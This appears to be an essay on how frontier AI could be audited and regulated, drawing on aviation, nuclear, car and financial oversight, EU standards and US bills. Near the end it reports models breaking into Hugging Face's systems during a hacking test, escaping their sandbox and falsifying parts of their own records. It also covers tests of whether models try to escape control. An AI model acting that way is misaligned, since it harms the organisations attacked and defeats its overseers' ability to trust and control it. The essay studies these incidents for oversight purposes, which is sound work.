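The same evaluators keep appearing in these agreements. METR is working inside Anthropic and has an assignment at OpenAI. Two of OpenAI's other assessors are small research organisations with pilots of six weeks and four months. By comparison, the NRC keeps permanent inspectors at every site, and the FAA's office for Boeing was badly overstretched even with about 45 people. A handful of evaluators can examine a few questions closely but must leave most of a company's claims unchecked.

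Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise if the auditing profession grows faster than its standards. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, said that access is of limited use without relevant expertise and that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) questions whether "auditing" is the right word. Financial auditors check accounts against agreed rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims about this that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

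This conflicts with Brundage and colleagues' case for auditors, which assumes that much of the evidence has to stay confidential and needs experts to interpret it. Both positions can be right, but about different claims. Whether every customer's request passes through a classifier is a factual question that a trustworthy auditor can answer without publishing the code. Estimating how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research requires contested judgement, and METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. For such questions, one organisation's verdict is a poor substitute for letting other scientists see the data.

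Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests moving more questions into the first group by having developers state specific safety claims that evaluators then try to verify or refute. Apollo's work at OpenAI will follow this pattern, starting with the claim that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control. A specific claim can still leave out the real danger, so evaluators also need freedom to investigate things the developer never mentioned.

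## Who writes the standards and who can stop a release

An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw in a model protects nobody unless someone has the power to act on the finding. For most dangerous products, the law gives that power to a public authority. These laws follow three main designs, which differ in who checks the product and whether it can reach customers before the authority has reviewed it.

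### Approval, self-certification and outside assessment

Aircraft and reactors need approval before use, so any doubt counts against the company. If the FAA isn't convinced that an airliner complies, the airliner can't carry passengers. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the US Food and Drug Administration is a strong regulator because a company can't market a drug to doctors without its permission. A big technology firm, it says, can treat a fine as a small business cost. The drawbacks of requiring approval are that it causes delays and the regulator needs many experts.

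The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes the safety standards for cars sold in the United States, and manufacturers certify their own cars, putting a label on each one stating that it complies. The agency doesn't approve cars before they are sold. It buys some new cars and tests them, investigates complaints, and can order a recall. The manufacturer has to fix a dangerous defect even if the car met every standard, so the law also covers hazards that nobody foresaw. But a recall happens only after the cars are on the road. Some General Motors engineers knew for about a decade that an ignition switch could slip and disable the airbags, yet the company didn't recall the cars until 2014. Its compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths.

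A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in minutes, much faster than a carmaker can repair a million cars. But the developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded, or weapon instructions that somebody has already copied. Recalls also depend on early accidents to reveal the defect. The General Motors deaths happened a few at a time, so a quicker recall would have prevented many of them. But an attack that kills thousands might come without smaller attacks before it.

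Many products sold in the European Union must go through conformity assessment, a check against legal requirements before sale. Makers of low-risk products usually do the check themselves, while riskier products need a notified body, an outside inspector of the kind that missed the fraudulent breast implants. Sometimes who does the check depends on whether the maker follows a standard. A toymaker that follows European standards covering all the safety requirements can assess its own toy, but one that departs from them needs a notified body to examine the design. National authorities can later order unsafe products off the market.

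OpenAI's release of Astra was most like the sale of a car in the United States, because the company itself decided that its product was fit to release. But no American authority had written safety standards for Astra to meet, as one has for cars.

### How an industry document gains legal force

The FAA's rule on aircraft systems requires that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable, but it doesn't specify how programmers should work. RTCA, a private nonprofit, publishes that guidance in DO-178C, the software standard described earlier. Engineers from manufacturers, suppliers and public authorities sit on RTCA's committees and agree on the text by consensus.

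DO-178C is not legally binding by itself, but the FAA gave it legal weight in 2013 by issuing a circular that recognised it as an acceptable means of compliance, a method the agency accepts for showing that an applicant has met a regulation. The FAA had done the same in 2011 for ARP4754A, a standard from the engineering society SAE International for developing aircraft and their systems.

A manufacturer then writes in its certification plan that it will follow DO-178C. Once the FAA has accepted the plan, its staff can check the work against the standard's objectives. The law doesn't require DO-178C, but a manufacturer that proposes another method has to persuade the FAA that it is just as good. Few companies want to do that in the middle of an expensive project, so the standard is close to compulsory in practice.

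Much of the detail in aviation rules comes from the industry that has to follow them. The public has some protection because the FAA sets the required outcome itself and can reject a standard or add conditions to it. If AI developers wrote a testing standard today, no American regulator would have a required outcome to compare it with.

This arrangement is also slow. RTCA published the previous version of its software standard in 1992 and DO-178C in 2011.

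### Europe's route from a request to presumed compliance

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use for hiring or credit decisions. The requirements are broad, so in 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the details. The process goes like this:

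1. A joint committee of experts, sent by national standards bodies, writes a draft.
2. The draft goes out for public consultation, and the committee deals with the comments.
3. The national bodies vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result as a European standard, or EN.
4. The Commission checks that the standard covers the legal requirements and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step makes it a harmonised standard. Authorities must then presume that a company following it complies with the legal requirements it covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. A company can ignore the standard but must then prove compliance another way. If suitable standards aren't available, the Commission can write "common specifications" with a similar legal effect.

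Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists how far each standard had got by 10 July:

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Passed the final vote; publication expected in the summer |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In public consultation until 20 August |
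| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | In public consultation until 16 July |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation finished; committee working through the comments |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; data quality | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

EN 18286 was the furthest along, but publication alone gives a company no presumption of compliance. The Commission still has to cite it.

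The delays have held up the law. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as machinery. In the summer of 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly so that companies would have the standards first, according to Danish Standards. Legislators who rely on a standards committee for the details also give it some influence over when the law starts.

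### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Frontier models fall under a separate part of the AI Act, which has no harmonised standard yet. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice serves in place of one. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code, and in August 2025 the Commission and the member states judged it adequate.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents, whether or not they sign. A signatory can rely on the Code to show compliance, while other developers have to show that their own methods are adequate. This is close to how the FAA treats DO-178C, though the Code doesn't create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and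 xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or hire experts to do so, and order changes. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

That lets a European regulator stop a frontier model, but developers don't need its approval before release. Signatories send the AI Office a report by the time they release a model, or shortly afterwards in some cases. The developer makes its own case and releases the model, and the authority can intervene later. This is closer to American car regulation than to aircraft certification. But the AI Office has a harder job than the car regulator, because the Code lets each developer define acceptable risk. To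 withdraw a model, officials might have to argue that the developer's criteria were too weak, without an official limit to cite.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some developers also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification body checks that the management system exists and works within a stated scope, such as certain products or offices.

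The certificate is useful evidence that a company has procedures, but it doesn't cover the safety of any model or show that the procedures catch every failure. The standard contains no pass mark for a dangerous ability and no limit on risk, so a company could judge a high risk acceptable under its own criteria, record the decision properly and keep its certificate. Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025. Four months later, contractors began using its models without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and nobody at the company noticed for almost a year.

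Conforming to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't bring presumed compliance with the AI Act. The standard helps an organisation pursue objectives that it largely chooses itself, while the Act's quality rules are meant to protect people from a particular system. The European committee therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286.

### Who can stop a release in the United States

The main American arrangements divide the work as follows:

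| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing at CAISI | Running; voluntary | The government, for its own tests | CAISI | Only the developer |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | The developer | Only the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer | The developer | Only the developer |
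| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the House | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements; the developer adds the rest | The developer; licensed verifiers assess the largest companies | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | A body founded by developers | Undecided; it would set standards for certifying auditors | Undecided |

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under access agreements with developers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a classified element to federal assessments and a new category of "covered frontier models", which, according to Legis1, officials had until 1 August 2026 to define. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that the order repeatedly describes the framework as voluntary. A developer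 can decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the government finds.

Several members of Congress want to make CAISI more permanent. An amendment from the House Science Committee (2026) would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and establish it by law, which would make it harder for a president to close but wouldn't by itself give it power over releases.

Compulsory testing wouldn't necessarily give an evaluator the power to stop a release either. OpenAI has proposed a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI could not block the model, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and CAISI has one team that needs six weeks per model. The team could finish eight or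 nine of the 20 evaluations, so more than half of the models would be released without one. This is a realistic risk, since AISI has already run out of time on Astra.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. But a developer with a weak framework can comply easily, and the penalty gives every developer a reason to promise less.

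New York came closer to regulating outcomes. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later negotiated a version that dropped the ban and followed California's law more closely, though it also created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has also passed a law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

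### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The month before, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a broader draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws. According to LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it had been referred to two committees by early September but had not moved further.

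The bill covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and adds duties as they get bigger. A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. A "very large" one, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. The verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards were good enough, not just whether it followed its framework.

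A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each applicant would propose its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would grant a licence only after finding these adequate and the applicant independent of the industry. This resembles a regulatory market, in which private bodies compete to regulate companies under government supervision. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses such markets. Hadfield argues that lawmakers should give more attention to building institutions that can produce rules, instead of only debating what the rules should be.

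The bill would also revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. They would still depend on the developer for work, because the developer chooses which verifier to hire.

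The bill's test for "safe enough" is a weak point. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. A model that brings $200 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $100 billion a year. An upper limit on risk like HSE's would normally rule out that kind of reasoning.

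Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

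This power can stop a release, but only if the risk is "present or impending", and no other federal body could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. An FAA official who is unsure about an aircraft can withhold the certificate, but a Secretary of Commerce who was unsure about a model would probably have to let the release go ahead.

The size thresholds could also become outdated. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, that model could fall outside the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned about rules tied to a model's characteristics and proposed regulating the developer as a company. The spending tiers partly follow that approach, but they apply to a company only after it has trained a model above the computing threshold.

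### Rival bills

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, including audits and reports on catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters hope to replace a patchwork of state regulations with one set of national rules. If the federal rules turned out to be weak, California could no longer compensate with stricter rules of its own in those areas.

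Another bipartisan group takes the opposite view. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs's office announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks, outside checks and incident reports, let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency, and leave states free to go further. Its sponsors were still collecting comments on the text.

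Anthropic has its own bill, which Politico published in October after the company had circulated it privately in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and that the government could block a model only after showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could act first and defend the order afterwards. The days spent in court could matter a great deal if a model were copying itself or helping an attacker.

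None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Congress had no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

### The developers' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

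They took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public must join FINRA and fund it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules and hears appeals.

The developers had at first wanted federal supervision too. A Lawfare article by an advocate of the FINRA model recounts that the author proposed it in April 2026, Google adopted it in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a body before the end of the year. The Treasury Secretary helped develop a version for the White House. But the draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), and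 the companies went ahead on their own.

The Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers are still unclear. Without legal backing, it can't make a developer join or stay. It would therefore be more like INPO than FINRA. INPO's peer reviews had little effect at Peach Bottom until the NRC shut the plant down.

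FINRA's history suggests that self-regulation needs supervision. According to the Cato Institute, gaps in self-regulators' performance led Congress to give the SEC much more power over their rules and disciplinary decisions in 1975. Even with this added oversight, FINRA's predecessor failed to properly police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, and the SEC censured it for this in 1996.

### A body like FINRA or an agency like the FAA?

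A supervised version of the developers' plan could still return. The alternative is a public agency that, like the FAA, sets requirements and approves products itself. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) raises five unresolved questions about the FINRA model: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. It is fair to judge an FAA-like agency by the same questions.

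An industry-funded body would have trouble staying independent. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the issuer-paid credit-rating agencies of the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA gives public members a majority on its board, but they can have conflicts of interest too. The problem is worse in AI because there are so few developers. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, which supports creating such a body, notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI version might start with a handful. If five developers shared the costs equally and one left, the body would lose a fifth of its income.

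No developer could cut an agency's budget by leaving, but a president who dislikes regulation can weaken an agency from above, as the executive order behind the NRC's overhaul shows. Boeing also kept important facts from the FAA, even though it didn't fund the agency. An agency would still be more independent, but by less than its source of money suggests.

The agency's advantage is clearer on national security. Unlike FINRA's examiners, examiners of frontier models will discover secrets of military value, which foreign spies will want. An agency can already employ people with security clearances and store classified material. But it would be tempted to classify too much, and the White House has already kept its voluntary testing framework secret. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what goes into public ratings, what only the developer sees, and which details are classified.

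They also doubt that allied governments would accept an American body funded by American companies, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Aviation regulators have had more success in gaining acceptance abroad. The FAA and its European counterpart rely on much of each other's certification work under a formal agreement. A regulator can usually trust a foreign agency because it can still check the agency's work itself, as the Europeans did after the 737 MAX crashes, when they carried out their own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

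A private body on the FINRA model could recruit talent more easily because it can pay more than the civil service. Access to developers' models depends more on the law than on which kind of body does the evaluating. Congress could order developers to open their models to either kind, whereas the current agreements depend on each company's consent. Recruitment may also be less of a problem for the government than it seems, because a few dozen very good people could do much of the work. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new industry of private firms.

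Neither approach solves the problem of measurement. Tests become too easy, their uncertainty often goes unreported, and a model may change soon after it is evaluated. An FAA-style certificate might therefore give people too much confidence in a model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a single day, and stating plainly that early results are provisional. That is sensible, but it has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001. A developer with a certified process can still approve a dangerous model, so a regulator would also need the power to stop a particular model.

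American constitutional law is a reason to give the power to stop a release to a government agency rather than a private body. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. A federal appeals court gave this view some support in 2024, when it ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body that ordered a developer to halt a release could expect a similar challenge, which might delay the halt when it was most urgent.

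An agency with the final say wouldn't have to write every test. Nguyen and colleagues would have neutral money pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, with no influence from industry money. Companies would fund shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Aviation is less strict, since manufacturers' engineers help to write RTCA's standards, but the FAA decides what those standards have to achieve. An AI agency could accept similar help from developers once it had set the required outcomes itself, but until then it would be safer to keep industry money from influencing the definitions.

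### Fixing standards early or waiting

The strongest reason to wait is that early standards may be wrong and hard to remove. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI has already retired cybersecurity tests that had become too easy for its models. If the law had required those tests, a developer could have kept claiming compliance by passing them after they stopped measuring anything useful.

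*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), calls this an evidence dilemma. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. This is a reasonable first step if officials have the staff and access to check those claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

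The drawback of waiting is that developers set standards in the meantime. They invented the safety framework, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among legislators on requiring developers to have and publish one. The FRONTIER Act would require these frameworks to incorporate widely accepted industry approaches, so a few companies' voluntary practices could become the legal minimum. The Standards Authority would extend this pattern to testing and auditing, and a future regulator would find it easier to adopt its rules than to start again. Meanwhile, developers can loosen their own standards, as Anthropic did when it changed its threshold for biological weapons.

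Both arguments are good, but they apply to different kinds of rules. Test questions, passing scores and computing thresholds go out of date quickly, unlike the duty to give examiners access, the power to stop a dangerous release and, probably, a limit on tolerable harm. The FAA has kept its one-in-a-billion limit since 1982, while RTCA has revised its software standard three times. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a clearly defined procedure for pausing or prohibiting dangerous models, and Congress could create one before there is agreement on the best virology test. The tests could go into a separate document that the agency revises often. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision, which would have the Under Secretary review the requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year.

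## Changes after release, incident reports and investigations

A regulator approves one version of a design, but manufacturers usually alter it before long, customers use it in new ways, and some dangers appear only in service. Aviation and nuclear power have rules for reopening an approval, reporting safety problems and investigating their causes. AI developers are only starting to build equivalents. Several gaps became clear in the summer of 2026, when companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

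### When a changed design needs new approval

FAA rules treat a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer has to show that the changed aircraft complies. A significant change normally has to meet the current rules, although unaffected parts can stay under the rules that applied to the original design. The FAA decides whether a change is significant by considering it together with earlier relevant changes, which makes it harder to redesign an aircraft through a series of small steps.

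Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a variant of a design that the FAA had first approved in 1967. As Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it spared airlines costly simulator training. Reusing an old approval is sensible for unchanged parts, but the manufacturer has to tell the regulator what changed. The FAA's certification engineers didn't know how much stronger Boeing had made MCAS.

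If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect, repair or restrict them. Nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the agency ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The next month, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA had the power to ground the fleet but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed in March.

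Nuclear operators decide for themselves whether a modification needs NRC approval, but they must do so by answering eight set questions. Several are about whether the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction that the safety analysis already covers. Others are about whether it could create a new type of accident, alter a limit that protects the barriers around the fuel, or replace a calculation method used in the analysis. If any answer is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment; otherwise it keeps a written justification that inspectors can read.

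An operator can answer the questions badly. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant between 2009 and 2011, and concluded that most of the redesign did not need prior approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked, engineers then found unexpected wear in thousands of others, and the plant never restarted. The NRC's inspector general later found that agency staff had missed shortcomings in Edison's evaluation.

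### Which changes to a model should reopen its evaluation

California's SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, large developers must describe in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. The nuclear arrangement is similar, but it includes eight questions for making that decision.

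The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to go through the whole risk management process before a new release or a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code also lists reasons to update a model's safety report, including further training, additional tools, more computing power for each answer, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses.

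It makes sense to include changes outside the model itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a test of how often one of its models tried to compromise computer infrastructure. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used the standard instructions and surrounding software of ChatGPT. Taking those away could therefore matter more than months of retraining. The four most common kinds of change call for different checks:

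| Change | What it can invalidate | A reasonable recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Test results for both ability and behaviour | A short set of tests, then the full set if scores move |
| New tools | The list of hazards | An analysis of what the tools can reach, then tests with the tools switched on |
| A removed safeguard | Every claim that relied on it | The evaluation that a separate product would get |
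| Wider access | Assumptions about who the users are | A new estimate of misuse, usually without new capability tests |

Wider access can increase the risk even if the model itself doesn't change. In the earlier example of a biological attack, ten groups a year were trying to misuse a model. If wider access raised the number to twenty, the expected number of attacks would double.

When the 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the blocking classifiers, a safeguard was missing and more people had access. Even if the company had noticed, SB 53 might not have required a new report, because the law's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. The contractors were rating answers, which is arguably development. A rule based on release dates can therefore fail to cover a large change in who has access to a dangerous ability.

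Small updates are a problem for any threshold. Suppose a developer updates a model twice a month, and each update raises the risk by 5%. No single update looks substantial, but after a year the risk is

1.05²⁴ ≈ 3.2 times

its original level. The developer should therefore compare each update with the last version it fully evaluated instead of with the previous update, much as the FAA takes earlier changes into account.

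Developers can fairly object that they can't repeat every test for every update. OpenAI's browser attack with Astra took 41 hours, and studies with human participants take months. A long re-evaluation could also delay a security fix. A fixed set of questions like the NRC's would address most of these problems, since engineers can answer them quickly and an outsider can check a sample later.

Anthropic has already tried something stricter during training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze all changes to its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, for about a month in April. It flagged problems in more than 10% of them, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before being used again. The freeze caused delays but was evidently possible, even at a company that was producing new environments faster than it could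 check them.

### Three channels for bad news

Aviation has three ways of learning from failures. The first is mandatory reporting. An American aircraft manufacturer has to tell the FAA about certain failures, such as a fire caused by a system fault, within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. Similarly, nuclear reactor operators have to notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and they send detailed written reports on many other events within 60 days. The regulator can then warn everybody who uses the same equipment. But people tend to report only what the rules require, and they have reason to keep quiet if a report could lead to a penalty.

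The second channel grew out of an accident on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a programme for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since. Its staff remove identifying details before they share a report. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents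 or crimes. ASRS has received around two million reports, but researchers can't use them to calculate how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

The third channel is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It can't write safety rules or fine anybody. The FAA must reply to its recommendations but can reject them. The board has been independent of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, since 1975. Federal law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

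If one agency did all three jobs, a mechanic who reported fitting the wrong part would be confessing to the people who could revoke their licence. An investigator who suspected that the agency had approved a bad design would have to accuse colleagues. Investigations can lead to criticism of the regulator, as in September 2019, when the NTSB criticised the assumptions about pilots' reactions that the FAA had accepted for the 737 MAX. Separation also protects enforcement, because if every confession brought immunity, a manufacturer could escape punishment for a deliberate violation by reporting it first.

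AI has the beginnings of the first channel but no real equivalent of the second. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but whistleblowers usually accuse their employer, whereas ASRS reports are often about the writer's own mistake. An AI engineer who accidentally left a test connected to the internet has no outside body like NASA to tell in confidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews nine safety-critical industries, treats such gaps as a matter of which organisation has which task.

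Copying ASRS would be harder for AI because there are so few frontier developers. A report about an unnamed airliner could come from any of thousands of crews, but one about an unnamed model that broke out of a test might point to one of five companies, and perhaps to a team of ten people. The operator of the reporting system would have to publish patterns from several reports, or wait until the details no longer identified anyone.

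### What AI developers have to report

Three sets of rules require developers to report incidents, though New York's are not yet in force. The California column follows the law's text. The New York details come from three law firms' accounts: Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For Europe, the procedure comes from the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the Code, and the shortest deadlines come from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

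| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury after tampering with or theft of a model, or after loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Closely follows California | Serious harm to people, property or rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
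| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days by severity, including 2 for critical infrastructure and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
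| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027; individual reports exempt from public records requests | Yearly report by the office | No general duty to publish reports |

New York's reporting period is shorter than California's, but it starts later. Suppose engineers notice a problem on 1 March and the company concludes on 1 April that it was an incident. New York's deadline would be 4 April. California's would be 16 March if noticing the problem counts as discovering the incident. A regulator who wants early warnings has to define when the reporting period starts as carefully as how long it lasts.

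The European procedure is the only one of the three that clearly resembles an accident investigation. Signatories have to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. They send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They also have to watch for incidents themselves, for example in news reports and research papers, and give users a way to report them. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm doubts that this will hold in practice, which is reasonable, since the AI Office both receives the reports and can propose penalties.

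California's definition did not cover the first big case. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below the billion dollars in the law's definition of catastrophe. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that late amendments limited the loss-of-control category to cases causing death or bodily injury. Without that limit, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident.

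KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. That exclusion covers only a model's deceptive behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. Some of the models also falsified parts of their own records. A regulator could argue that they deceived the developer, but would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The state chose the narrower reading, and New York's similar definition would probably leave the same doubt.

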